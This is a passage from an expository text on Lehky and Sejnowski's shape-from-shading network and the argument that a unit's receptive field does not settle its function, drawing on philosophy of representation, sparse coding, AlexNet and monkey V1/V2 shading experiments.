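The outgoing weights divided the hidden units differently from the incoming ones. Sejnowski and Lehky found that a hidden unit's outgoing weights tended to vary either across the columns of the output grid or across its rows, but not both. Some units therefore mainly affected the network's estimate of orientation, and others its estimate of curvature. A few units with circular fields had a different pattern that distinguished the larger principal curvature from the smaller one.

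Sejnowski and colleagues numbered the resulting classes 1, 2 and 3. The table gives them descriptive names instead.

| Class | Receptive field | Outgoing weights | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation units (type 1) | Oriented, like a simple cell's | Differ between columns, with little difference between rows | Direction of greatest curvature |
| Convexity units (type 2) | Oriented, like a simple cell's | Differ between the convex and concave rows, with little difference between columns | Whether the surface is convex or concave |
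| Ratio units (type 3) | Circularly symmetric | Differ between the rows for the larger and smaller curvatures | Ratio of the two principal curvatures |

The orientation units come closest to doing what their receptive fields suggest. When active, one unit in the published diagrams strongly favored some output columns, and therefore some orientations, over others, with little difference between convex and concave surfaces.

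The convexity units also had oriented fields and behaved like simple cells when tested with bars, so a physiologist would have recorded a preferred angle for each. Surprisingly, their outgoing weights depended little on that angle. One such unit strongly inhibited the output units for convex surfaces at every orientation, so its activity was evidence against a convex surface. When it fell quiet, those output units were free to respond.

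The symmetry of the ratio units helps explain them. A circular field in the middle of the patch has no preferred angle, so it is poorly suited to indicating orientation. A half turn also leaves it unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a centered bump from the matching hollow. It can still respond differently to a round dome and a long ridge. After center-surround filtering, a dome produces a round spot of activity, which fits a circular field well, while a ridge produces a strip, which extends into the surround. But the size of the response also depends on how sharply the surface bends, so one such unit could not measure the ratio by itself. Sejnowski and Lehky were more tentative about this class, writing that the unit "appears to contain information about the ratios".

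Their course notes describe the sizes of the groups only loosely, with most units having oriented fields and a few having circular ones. They also did not present the classes as perfectly separate. The units "tended" to distinguish orientation or curvature, and some combinations of units might have provided information that was not apparent in the individual units.

The training procedure did not require this division of labor. The hidden units could have represented combinations of orientation and curvature, since each output unit had to respond to one, but separate contributions were enough because the output units could combine them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an output unit responds most to a convex surface at 90 degrees and has a bias of −3. Hidden units that respond to 90 degrees add 2 to its total, and those that respond to convex surfaces add another 2. With both contributions,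 the total is 1 and the output is 0.73. With only one, the total is −1 and the output is 0.27, and with neither, the output is 0.05. The output unit therefore responds strongly only to the combination, even though no hidden unit represents it.

### Output units and complex cells

Sejnowski and Lehky also tested the output units with bars of light, varying the bars' position, orientation, width and length. All the units preferred bars at particular orientations, as expected, since training had given each unit a preferred orientation for curved surfaces. Their other responses to bars followed less obviously from the training.

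A hidden unit had separate regions where light excited or inhibited it, so moving a bar a short way could reverse the bar's effect. An output unit responded equally to a bar at its preferred orientation anywhere in its receptive field. Complex cells in the cortex show the same tolerance for changes in position.

Sejnowski and Lehky traced this tolerance to the hidden units that fed each output unit. Some of these preferred the same orientation but had different phases, so their excitatory and inhibitory strips lay in different places. In the simplest case, two hidden units, A and B, have opposite fields, so light on a strip that excites one inhibits the other. Suppose each has a total input of −2 when there is no bar, which gives an output of 0.12. A bar on one of A's excitatory strips raises A's total to 0 and lowers B's to −4, so their outputs become 0.50 and 0.02. If the bar moves to a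 neighboring strip, the outputs swap. An output unit that receives both with a weight of 1 gets 0.52 from the pair with the bar in either position, compared with 0.24 without a bar.

Without the curve of the logistic function, the output unit would not respond to the bar. If the hidden units output their totals unchanged, the rise of 2 in one would cancel the fall of 2 in the other. The changes in the two outputs would also cancel exactly if both totals had been 0 before the bar appeared.

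This arrangement resembles the hierarchy Hubel and Wiesel proposed, in which simple cells feed complex cells. Training favored it because the correct answer did not depend on the position of the surface's center. But the resemblance is limited evidence for their hierarchy, because Sejnowski and Lehky designed the network so that the output units received signals only from the hidden units. Any position tolerance in the output layer therefore had to come from combining those signals.

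The output units were also strongly end-stopped, and Sejnowski and colleagues compared them with end-stopped complex cells in the cortex. In their explanation, the units responded less to a long bar because its end entered an inhibitory region.

The task may partly explain this. A long, uniform bar produces a pattern in the input units somewhat like that of a ridge, which does not curve along its length. Half of the 24 output units represented the smaller principal curvature and were trained to respond when the surface also curved in that direction. A ridge should therefore excite them weakly, and perhaps a long bar does too. But this does not explain end-stopping in the 12 units for the larger curvature.

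Sejnowski and colleagues predicted from this result that if end-stopped cells in the cortex do a similar job, they should be selectively tuned to the curvature of surfaces. Physiologists could test this by recording the cells' responses to shaded images as well as bars.

### Retraining and spare units

The weights in the published diagrams came from a single run. When Sejnowski and Lehky retrained the network from other random starting weights, they always found similar receptive fields and the same three types of unit, though the details of the receptive fields varied from run to run.

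The number of units that developed no pattern of connections also varied. Sejnowski and Lehky said that the network needed about 20 units and that any extra ones always underwent "cell death", meaning that they served no useful purpose and that removing them did not change the network's performance.

Retraining makes it unlikely that the three types were an accident of the starting weights, but it does not show that every network trained to estimate curvature would develop them. Every run used the same kind of input units and the same grid of output units, with orientation along one side and curvature along the other. A hidden unit could therefore specialize in one of these properties by having outgoing weights that varied along only one side of the grid. If the output units had represented the surface in another way, such as by its curvature along several fixed directions, the hidden units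 might have developed other specializations.

### Evidence from weights and evidence from experiments

In the bar tests, Sejnowski and Lehky changed the network's input and measured the units' responses. The claims that hidden units respond like simple cells and output units like end-stopped complex cells therefore rest on observed behavior. The incoming weights also supported the claim about hidden units.

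Sejnowski and Lehky inferred the functions in the table of classes mainly from the pattern of each unit's outgoing weights, together with their knowledge of what each output unit represented. This method is stronger here than it would be in most networks, because a hidden unit could affect the answer only through its 24 outgoing connections, and the designers had decided what the output unit at the end of each one represented. If a weight is positive, more activity in the hidden unit must raise that output unit's activity, provided the other hidden units stay the same, so no experiment is needed to establish the direction of the effect.

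The size of the effect is harder to read from a diagram, because it also depends on how much the hidden unit's activity changes from one image to another. Suppose one unit has an outgoing weight of 3 but its activity only ranges from 0.50 to 0.52. It can change an output unit's total by only 0.06, so it acts almost like a constant bias. Another unit with a weight of 1 and activity ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 can change the total by 0.8, even though its square in the diagram would be a third as large.

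Removing units would measure their importance more directly, but the course notes describe removing only the spare units. This showed that the network did not need them, but did not test the functions assigned to the other units. If the convexity units do what their outgoing weights suggest, removing all of them should make the network confuse bumps with hollows but leave its estimates of orientation largely intact. Removing the orientation units should do the opposite. Removing a single unit of either kind might have little effect if others supply similar information, and Sejnowski and Lehky thought that information about the curvature of a particular surface lay in the pattern of activity across the whole hidden layer.

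## Why a receptive field does not settle a unit's function

The hidden units of the shading network responded to bars and edges, but they helped to estimate curvature from images that contained neither. In *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*, Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) used this result to argue against inferring a cell's function from what excites it, a habit they called the "receptive-field-to-function inference rule".

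The argument has three premises:

1. Simple cells respond best to bars and edges, and researchers have inferred from this that the cells' function is to detect the boundaries of objects.
2. The hidden units in the shading network have receptive fields similar to those of simple cells.
3. The hidden units help to extract curvature from shading. They do not detect boundaries.

Units with such receptive fields can therefore do something other than detect boundaries, so a receptive field alone is not enough to determine a unit's function.

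One network is enough for this argument because it is a counterexample to the rule that a unit's receptive field settles its function. The network need not resemble the brain in other ways. Simple cells may still detect boundaries, but Churchland and Sejnowski wrote that they might instead extract curvature, as in the network, or some other surface property such as texture.

They also had a more direct reason for doubting that all these cells detect boundaries. Boundaries take up little of most images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars or edges. If the cells only detected boundaries, few of them would be useful for any one image. This argument is weaker than the counterexample, because a system that detects boundaries needs separate cells for each position and orientation, so most of them would be silent at any moment however well the system worked. Under Barlow's second dogma,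 having few active neurons is even an advantage. But Churchland and Sejnowski also pointed out that shaded and textured surfaces partly activate the cells, and a later stage could use those weaker responses.

In this argument, a unit's function is what it contributes to a larger system, as in "the heart's function is to pump blood." In mathematics, a function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. A hidden unit's incoming weights and bias completely settle its function in that mathematical sense, because they determine how active it will be for every possible image. One can accept the argument's conclusion and still say that a hidden unit detects an oriented pattern of contrast, but that description does not tell us how the rest of the system uses the pattern.

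### Receptive field, projective field or both

The counterexample supports the claim that a unit's receptive field alone does not determine its function. One could make the stronger claim that the unit's outgoing connections alone determine its function, or hold that function depends on both.

Some early wording suggests the bolder claim. In their course notes, Sejnowski and Lehky wrote that they discovered the function of a hidden unit only by examining its outputs. But they also described the projective field as "the missing information", which implies that it adds to what the receptive field provides. They were clearer in *Nature*, where they warned against deducing function "solely" from receptive fields and ended their title with "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields".

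An invented example shows why they were right to say "both". Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2. Horizontal stripes give them activities of 0.8 and 0.2, and vertical stripes give them 0.2 and 0.8. An experimenter who recorded from them would call h1 a detector of horizontal stripes and h2 a detector of vertical ones.

One network subtracts h2 from h1, using outgoing weights of 1 and −1. Another adds them, using weights of 1 and 1.

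| Image | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Faint horizontal stripes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The difference between the two hidden units' activities is positive for horizontal stripes and negative for vertical ones, so it indicates orientation. Their sum is the same for both orientations but falls when the stripes are faint, so it indicates the stripes' overall strength. A network that only adds the activities cannot distinguish horizontal from vertical, although both of its hidden units have a preferred orientation. The convexity units in the shading network were a similar case.

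Now suppose that the outgoing weights stay at 1 and −1, but h1 responds to brightness in the left half of the image and h2 to brightness in the right half. The difference indicates which side is brighter. If the two units received signals from the left and right ears instead, the difference would indicate which ear hears the louder sound. The outgoing weights are the same in all these networks, so they do not determine the function either.

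The example also shows that a unit's own receptive and projective fields are not enough to determine its function. The receptive field of h1 and its outgoing weight of 1 are the same whether the network subtracts or adds, so someone who knew everything about h1 and nothing about h2 could not tell whether h1 was helping to indicate orientation or strength. Churchland and Sejnowski reached a similar conclusion from NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. When they compared versions trained from different starting weights, they found that the individual hidden units differed greatly but the groupings of letters and sounds across the whole hidden layer were similar. They suggested that a single neuron carries information only in relation to other neurons in a small group.

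A network could also compute the sum and the difference at once. Then h1 would contribute to estimates of both orientation and strength, so it would have no single true function. A functional description would still be useful, because it could list the unit's effects on each readout, and that list may be short. In this case the two readouts together also preserve the original activities. Adding 1.0 and 0.6 and dividing by 2 gives 0.8, the activity of h1, and subtracting 0.6 from 1.0 and dividing by 2 gives 0.2, the activity of the other unit.

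Each hidden unit in the shading network connected to 24 output units, so it could have contributed to 24 unrelated results. Sejnowski and Lehky could describe most units in a few words because their outgoing weights happened to form simple patterns across the output grid.

### Reversing the signs

Logistic units have a symmetry that provides another argument against interpreting receptive fields alone. Reversing the sign of a unit's total input, a, changes its output from s(a) to 1 − s(a):

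s(−a) = 1 / (1 + e^a) = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) = 1 − s(a)

Suppose that we reverse the sign of a hidden unit's bias and all its incoming weights. An image that used to give it an activity of h now gives it an activity of 1 − h. If its outgoing weight to an output unit was v, we change that to −v. The output unit used to receive vh from the hidden unit and now receives

−v(1 − h) = vh − v

Adding v to the output unit's bias makes up the difference. If we do the same for every output unit, the network will produce the same outputs as before for every image.

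For example, suppose that the outgoing weight is 2 and an image gives the hidden unit an activity of 0.8. The hidden unit then contributes 1.6 to the output unit's total. After the reversal, the activity is 0.2 and the weight is −2, so the contribution is −0.4. Raising the output unit's bias by 2 restores the original total.

A physiologist who tested the hidden unit would find its excitatory and inhibitory regions swapped, so a unit that preferred a bright bar would now prefer a dark one. We can reverse any combination of the shading network's 27 hidden units in this way, which gives 2^27, or about 134 million, versions of the network with different receptive fields and identical outputs. Accuracy on the training images therefore gives no reason to prefer one version to another.

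A reversal changes how we should describe a unit without changing the network's estimates. In the published diagrams, the activity of one convexity unit counted against a convex surface. After a reversal, it would count in favor of one, but the network would respond to every bump and hollow as it did before.

Reversing the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights preserves the effect of an image change through the hidden unit. If brightening a spot in the image raised an output unit's total through this unit before the reversal, it still does afterward, because the two sign changes cancel. We therefore learn little from the sign of an incoming weight until we combine it with the signs of the outgoing weights.

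The same procedure works in networks with several hidden layers of logistic units. One reverses the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adjusts the biases in the next layer. This does not work for rectified linear units, which are common in more recent networks and output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. But one can double such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. The unit then responds twice as strongly to every image that activates it, though its contribution is the same.

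### When a unit's effect depends on the image

In the shading network, the sign of an outgoing weight shows whether a hidden unit raises or lowers an output unit's activity. An additional hidden layer can make the direction of the effect depend on the image.

Suppose a hidden unit H excites two units in the next layer, P and Q, with a weight of 2 to each. P excites an output unit with a weight of 1, and Q inhibits it with a weight of −1. How much P and Q each respond to a change in H depends on their total input, because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle and almost flat at either end. Its slope at an output of s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the total input is 0 but only about 0.018 when it is −4.

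On one image, P's total is 0 and Q's is −4. If we raise H's activity by 0.1, both totals rise by 0.2. P's output rises by about 0.050 and Q's by about 0.004, so the output unit's total rises by about 0.046. On another image, P's total is −4 and Q's is 0, so the same increase in H lowers the output unit's total by about 0.046.

For a small change in H, the size and direction of the effect on the output unit's total, per unit of change, are given by

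Σ_k c_k s_k (1 − s_k) v_k

Here v_k is the weight from H to unit k in the next layer, s_k is that unit's output, and c_k is the weight from it to the output unit. The weights stay the same from image to image, but the slopes s_k (1 − s_k) change. With more layers, one multiplies the weights and slopes along each route from H to the output and adds up the products.

In a deep network, "projective field" could therefore refer to H's outgoing weights or to its effects on the final output. Only the weights are the same for every image. Lehky and Sejnowski had less need for this distinction because their hidden units connected directly to the outputs. Even in their network, the size of a hidden unit's effect on an output unit depended on the image, because an output unit whose activity is near 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change in its total input.

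Averaging the effects over many images does not solve the problem. If the two images in the example were equally common, H's average effect on the output would be zero, even though H affects the output in both cases.

### The designers' labels

Sejnowski and Lehky could interpret the outgoing weights because they had designed the output layer and knew what each unit in it represented. Researchers studying a brain do not start with that knowledge, so one might object that the designers' labels revealed more about what the hidden units did than the projective fields did.

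The objection is partly right. Without labels, the outgoing weights would show only that a hidden unit raised the activity of some output units and lowered that of others. But the labels could be tested. If "convex" and "concave" had been swapped by mistake, anyone could have found the error by presenting an image of a bump and seeing which output units responded. Someone who had never seen the design could use the same test to learn what the output units responded to.

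That reply relies on receptive fields again, because finding out what excites a unit also requires presenting images and recording responses. The result depends on which images are chosen. When Sejnowski and Lehky tested the output units with bars, the units responded like end-stopped complex cells. A physiologist who used only bars might label the output units detectors of short bars, and would then conclude from the hidden units' outgoing weights that the hidden units helped to detect short bars.

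A good reason to prefer the label "curvature" is that training adjusted the weights to bring the outputs closer to the true curvatures, and the output units' responses to bars were a side effect. This reason depends on the network's history, which someone who had only the finished weights would not know.

The network's outputs also had no further use. Suppose they controlled a robot hand that closed around bumps and reached into hollows. If the network mistook a hollow for a bump, the hand would fail to grasp the object. This failure would give us a reason to call the response a mistake without asking what the designers intended.

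### Information that nothing uses

The output of the network that adds h1 and h2 does not distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, but an experimenter recording from h1 and h2 could easily tell the two orientations apart. The hidden units might therefore seem to represent orientation whether or not anything uses the information.

deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, considered an extreme case. They imagined two neurons in the middle temporal area, a part of the cortex thought to represent visual motion. The neurons receive the same information and respond identically to every stimulus, but one has no axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's signals to other cells. A recording would reveal equal amounts of information about motion in both. deCharms and Zador argued that if the neuron without an axon represents anything, it does so only for the experimenter.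 In their view, a neural representation has to have content, which is the information the signal carries, and a function, which is its effect on thought or behavior.

DeCharms and Zador also described a neuron with a constant rhythm of ten impulses a second. A circuit needs this rhythm to pass on its signals, so removing the neuron would disrupt behavior. But the rhythm does not vary with what the animal senses or does, so it carries no information about either. They therefore counted the neuron as part of the computation but not as part of the representation. The neuron is a counterexample to the claim that outgoing connections alone determine function, at least if that function is to represent something. A hidden unit with large outgoing weights and almost constant activity would be a similar case.

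Another of deCharms and Zador's examples is a neuron that responds to complex features of sound. While the animal sleeps, the neuron's only effect is to trigger a startle when there is a loud noise, so they concluded that its signal then indicates only the onset of a loud noise. This is more debatable, because we would normally say that a fire alarm with a disconnected bell still has the function of detecting fires, and one could say the same of the neuron during sleep. They were describing how the signal is used at a particular time, which may differ from the purpose the neuron usually serves.

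Recording from a neuron while an animal behaves can provide some evidence of whether the animal uses that neuron's activity. Every neuron's activity varies partly at random, and if the neuron influences behavior, some of that variation should show up in what the animal does. So if two neurons respond to stimuli in the same way but have independent noise, the activity of the one that drives behavior will correlate more closely with behavior. deCharms and Zador noted that this method fails if the noise is also identical, and that experimenters would then have to disturb the neurons to see which one matters.

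Even in artificial networks without noise, we often have to remove a unit to find out what it contributes. Two hidden units with identical incoming weights and biases always have the same activity, h. Together they send 2h to an output unit whether their weights to it are 2 and 0 or both 1. We cannot tell these two networks apart by recording the activities of their units, but we can by removing one of the hidden units. This always halves the pair's contribution if both weights are 1, but if they are 2 and 0, it takes away all or none of it, depending on which unit we remove.

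### Dretske and Millikan on content

Philosophers disagree about whether a signal's content depends more on the information it carries or on how something uses it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske began with information. Roughly, a signal carries the information that a surface is convex if, given some background conditions, the signal makes this certain and it would not be certain otherwise. Nobody has to receive the signal. For example, a tree's rings carry information about its age even if nobody counts them.

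The information that activity in the shading network can carry depends on the background conditions. If the light always comes from above and there are no saddles, both an image and the network's activity can carry the information that a surface is convex. Neither can if the light might come from below, because a bump and a hollow can then produce the same image.

A signal carries information about many things. A convexity unit's activity depends on whether the surface is convex, but also on the surface's angle and, more directly, on the pattern of light in the image. If we consider only the information that the unit carries, we have no reason to say that it represents convexity rather than one of these other properties.

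Error is another difficulty. Suppose a bar painted on a flat card excites the output units in the same way as a curved surface. Because flat cards can also produce this activity, the activity does not carry the information that the surface is curved. Dretske's original account therefore treats the case as a lack of information rather than false information, although it is natural to say that the network has mistaken the card for something curved.

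Ruth Millikan gave the user of the signal a larger role in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, the arrangement survived because the signal's past users succeeded in some way, and the signal's content depends on what had to be true for that success. The same condition may not hold now, so the signal can be wrong.

Some bacteria contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field points downwards as well as north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. A bar magnet can lead them up to the surface instead. Dretske pointed out in 1986 that one could deny that the bacterium's magnets have misled it, because they still correctly indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Millikan replied in 1989 that we should ask what the parts of the bacterium that use the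 signal need. They need it to point towards water with little oxygen, so near the bar magnet the signal is false.

We can apply Millikan's approach to the shading network by treating the output layer as the user of the hidden units' signals. Training kept the weights because they led to accurate estimates of curvature, so a response to a painted bar would be an error. This is only an analogy, because the output units have no needs of their own and training favored accurate estimates of curvature only because Sejnowski and Lehky chose that task. The answer to the objection about labels depended on the same history.

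Dretske's account corresponds only roughly to receptive fields, and Millikan's only roughly to projective fields. Millikan's account depends on which conditions in the world made the user's past actions successful, and outgoing connections alone don't show this. Dretske later gave use a larger role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where he proposed that an internal state becomes a representation when it comes to control behavior because of what it indicates. That view requires both information and use, as does the definition that deCharms and Zador later adopted.

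Churchland and Sejnowski approached content as a question for neuroscience. They wrote that nervous systems represent the information a species needs for its way of life rather than every aspect of the environment. They expected a theory of content to explain what neural states do within the whole system. But they rejected the "Neurobiologists' Dream", the hope that the answers will become clear once we know the shape, physiology and connections of every neuron. They thought researchers would also need to know how large numbers of neurons interact over time.

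They addressed these questions at greater length in their 1992 book, *The Computational Brain*. In a review of the same title, Bridgeman (1993) described the book's broad aim as understanding "how neurons give rise to a mental life". Bridgeman considered the book reductionism at its best because it led the reader through many levels between neurons and mental life.

### Neural codes and their readers

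Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" a property of a stimulus if its firing varies with that property. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argued that this is often misleading, partly because the relationship between the firing and the property depends on details of the experiment that the firing does not convey.

In the shading network, for example, a hidden unit's activity varies with orientation and position when the experimenter presents only bars, but with curvature and the direction of the light when the experimenter presents only curved surfaces. An activity of 0.8 could occur in either experiment. The experimenter can interpret it because they know which images are in use, but the output units receive only the activity.

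A year later, *Neural coding* (Brette, 2019) answered commentaries on the article. One of them discussed the cells that make the heart beat. These cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so an observer could use their firing rate to estimate running speed, but it would be odd to say that they encode it. The commentators thought that a reasonable analysis of coding would not conclude that they do. Brette replied that they had not explained what would make an analysis reasonable.

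One answer is to look at the cells' effects. Their firing makes the heart contract and pump blood, which is a better guide to their function than the correlation with speed. Other commentators similarly proposed that researchers ask what the brain can decode from neural activity, rather than what an experimenter can. Brette objected that the brain does not literally decode anything, because a decoder turns a signal back into the original message, while the brain turns neural activity into more neural activity. Similarly, the readout h1 − h2 has a value of 0.6, which we interpret as horizontal stripes, but it is only another number within the network.

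Treating a neuron's activity as a message leads to a regress. Something has to read the message, and if the reader's response is another message, that needs a reader too. Brette cited an argument by Robert Mirski and Mark Bickhard that the interpreter of a code must already know about both the signals and the things they stand for, but a theory of representation is supposed to explain that knowledge.

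How serious the regress is depends on what the units that read a unit's output have to do. An output unit only does simple arithmetic on its inputs, which requires no knowledge of curvature. In an animal, the chain of effects also leads to muscles, movement and the results of movement, so a unit's contribution to behavior does not depend on an endless series of units reading one another. Researchers can often stop tracing the chain earlier. The statement that a convexity unit inhibits the output units for convex surfaces is true and informative, whatever happens after that.

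But tracing these effects would not explain how an animal comes to experience a surface as curved. Brette thought talk of encoding hid this problem. The proposed solution was to think of representations as processes with certain properties rather than as coded messages.

In a commentary written with Anne Sereno, Lehky agreed that it is a problem to define codes by reference to something outside the brain, such as a neuron's preferred orientation. They suggested looking instead at the activity of whole populations of neurons and at the relations between different patterns of activity. Brette replied that it is the observer who notices those relations, and that the patterns have them without representing them.

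In the invented example, the activities for strong and faint horizontal stripes, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.1), have the same ratio, but h1 − h2 and h1 + h2 both differ between the two images. The constant ratio matters to the network only if a later unit responds to it, so we have to look at the outgoing connections to tell whether the two units represent orientation independently of strength.

Brette also argued that it is a mistake to explain a system of coupled parts by saying that one part causes an effect in another. In a set of gears, for example, every wheel constrains the others, so an explanation has to describe how they work together. The shading network avoids this difficulty because it is feedforward, so a hidden unit's activity cannot affect its own input. In the cortex, a neuron's signals can return to it through other cells, so its measured receptive field may partly result from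 its own output.

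## Other routes to the same receptive fields, and what visual cortex does with shading

The hidden units of the shading network resemble simple cells in the brain, which raised the possibility that simple cells help to estimate curvature. The resemblance is not strong evidence for this, because networks trained for quite different purposes also develop oriented receptive fields.

### Sparse coding

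Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a system to describe small patches of natural photographs. The description had to preserve the information in the patch and be sparse, meaning only a few of the system's many units should be active for any one patch. The training made no reference to curvature, objects or boundaries.

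The system describes a patch as a sum of patterns called basis functions:

I(x, y) ≈ Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)

Here I is the patch, φ_i is the basis function belonging to unit i, and a_i is that unit's activity, which can be positive or negative. For each patch, the system looks for the activities that minimize a cost:

E = Σ_xy [I(x, y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. The constant λ sets the importance of sparseness relative to accuracy, and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field mainly used log(1 + x²) for S(x), and the other functions they tried gave similar results.

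This penalty is lower when activity is concentrated in a few units. If σ is 1 and two units have activities of 5 and 0, the penalty is log 26, or about 3.26. If the activities are 3 and 4, their squares still add up to 25, but the penalty is log 10 + log 17, or about 5.14. If both pairs reconstruct the patch equally well, the system will use one unit rather than two.

Once the system has found the activities, it adjusts the basis functions to reduce the remaining error:

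Δφ_i(x, y) = η ⟨a_i [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

Î is the reconstruction, η is a small constant, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many patches. If a unit has positive activity when the reconstruction is too dark at some point, its basis function becomes slightly brighter there.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. They first filtered the photographs to weaken the broad, gradual changes in brightness that dominate such scenes, much as the center-surround inputs did in the shading network. The basis functions began as random patterns and stabilized after about 400,000 patches.

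By then the vast majority were oriented and confined to a small part of the patch, and different ones suited coarser or finer detail. Olshausen and Field also mapped the units' receptive fields with single spots, as a physiologist would, and found they looked very similar to the basis functions. On average the fields were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells. Each unit responded to a range of spatial frequencies about 1.1 octaves (doublings) wide, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells.

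Not every efficient way of describing images gives this result. Principal components analysis finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. When Olshausen and Field applied it to natural scenes, most of the patterns spread across the whole patch and did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. The result also depends on the training images. The sparse coding system learned single pixels when trained on artificial images of scattered bright and dark pixels, and gratings when trained on images made from a few gratings.

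The oriented fields therefore reflect the many lines and edges in natural scenes. This partly supports the name "edge detector", because a unit in the sparse code matches a structure common in its surroundings, as Barlow's third dogma would suggest. The shading network's images contained no edges, so its oriented fields must have had a different origin.

In the sparse coding system, each basis function gives both the weights through which the patch drives a unit and the pattern that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The unit's receptive field and projective field therefore have nearly the same shape. A unit that responds best to an edge adds an edge to the reconstruction, so a name based on its receptive field also fairly describes what it does. In the shading network, a unit with a similar receptive field might instead lower the activity of every output unit for convex surfaces.

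### Oriented filters in image classifiers

Image classifiers provide another example. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network, now called AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three color channels. Many became striped or edge-like patterns at various angles and scales, and others became blobs of color.

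Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet by backpropagation, as Lehky and Sejnowski had trained the shading network, but gave it only category labels as correct answers. The filters' outputs pass through seven more layers before the network produces an answer. One oriented filter can therefore help the network recognize a striped animal, a fence and the rim of a cup, and neither "edge" nor "curvature" would fully describe its function.

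### What this implies about simple cells

These results strengthen the claim that a unit's receptive field is not enough to determine its function. Units with similar receptive fields also help to reconstruct and classify images, and their effects on later stages differ from system to system. The claim therefore no longer rests on the shading network alone, which could have been dismissed as a curiosity that arose from an unusual task.

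The same results weaken any inference that simple cells compute curvature. Suppose oriented receptive fields had a 90 percent chance of developing in a brain that used simple cells to estimate curvature, and the same chance in a brain that used them only to describe images economically. Finding oriented fields would then favor neither hypothesis. Lehky and Sejnowski's main conclusion still holds, because it requires only that cells with such fields could do something other than detect edges.

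The hypotheses are also compatible with each other. A cortical cell sends signals to many others, and Olshausen and Field argued that a sparse code gives later stages a more efficient representation. Simple cells could form such a code, and some of the cells that receive it could use it to estimate curvature while others use it to find boundaries.

Researchers have not settled what orientation selectivity is good for. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) describes the usual models of primary visual cortex (V1), in which simple cells act as oriented filters. These models work reasonably well for gratings but fail to account for responses to natural images. If simple cells were only oriented filters, their advantage over the center-surround filters already in the retina would be unclear.

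### Shading in early visual cortex

Physiologists can at least test whether cortical cells respond to shading, and Lehky, Sejnowski and Robert Desimone did so in a study published in 1992. They recorded from complex cells in the striate cortex of monkeys while presenting hundreds of images, including bars, gratings, random textures and shaded surfaces. The textures and shaded surfaces tended to produce the strongest responses. The researchers also trained a small network to imitate each cell so that they could predict its responses to images not used in training.

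This shows the danger of naming a cell after its best stimulus when the experimenter has tried only bars and edges. But a strong response to a shaded surface shows only what input drives the cell, not that the brain uses the response to work out the surface's shape.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2002), in *Neural activity in early visual cortex reflects behavioral experience*, addressed that question more directly by comparing cells' responses with what monkeys could see. They recorded from 410 units in V1 and 138 in V2, the next visual area, in two rhesus monkeys. Some of these units were small groups of neurons that the electrode could not separate. The monkeys looked at a screen filled with a ten-by-ten array of discs, each shaded like a sphere lit from above, below, left or right.

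If one disc is shaded as if lit from above and all the others as if lit from below, people see a single bump among hollows, and it seems to pop out of the display. The effect is weaker when the light comes from the side. It is weakest for discs that are white in one half and dark in the other, although these have the strongest contrast.

Lee and colleagues placed one disc over a cell's receptive field and changed only the discs around it. In one display the central disc was the odd one out, and in another all the discs were the same. They measured the difference between the two responses as

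(R_odd − R_uniform) / (R_odd + R_uniform)

A value of 0 means the surrounding discs made no difference, and a value of 0.15 means the response to the odd disc was about 35 percent stronger.

Before training, V1 cells responded at most slightly more to a shaded disc when it was the odd one out. Their first responses, 40 to 100 milliseconds after the display appeared, were 1.5 to 2 times as strong for the two-tone discs as for the shaded ones, so contrast seemed to matter most. Lee and colleagues then trained each monkey to find the odd disc, over 15 sessions of 1,200 trials. Afterwards, V1 cells responded significantly more to shaded discs that were the odd one out, starting about 100 milliseconds after the display appeared. There was little or no such effect for the two-tone discs.

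V2 cells already showed the effect for most of the shaded discs before training, and it was about 1.5 to 2 times as strong as in V1. In 30 V2 units recorded from one monkey after training, the effect averaged 0.13 to 0.16 for the four kinds of shaded disc, but only 0.03 and 0.008 for the two-tone discs.

Lee and colleagues suggested that V2 may be the first cortical area sensitive to surface shape, and that V1 acquires its sensitivity through feedback from V2 or other areas. The delay in V1 and the results of a further experiment fit this proposal. When the monkeys had to watch for a faint dot elsewhere on the screen, the effect in V1 became insignificant for some of the shaded discs, while V2 was less affected.

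If V1 depends on feedback in this way, it differs from the shading network, where signals traveled in only one direction and a hidden unit's response to a patch could not depend on neighboring patches or on the usefulness of the image. But the experiment does not settle whether V1 also provides signals used to estimate curvature. About 70 percent of the V1 cells that Lee and colleagues encountered responded to at least one of the shaded discs, and a hidden unit in the shading network could help the output units detect a bump without detecting one by itself.

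The experiment also could not show whether cells were tuned to curvature, because every shaded disc represented a sphere, which has no direction of greatest curvature for a cell to prefer. Lee and colleagues did not sort their cells by end-stopping, so they did not test the shading network's prediction that end-stopped cells should be tuned to surface curvature.

### Solid shape in area V4

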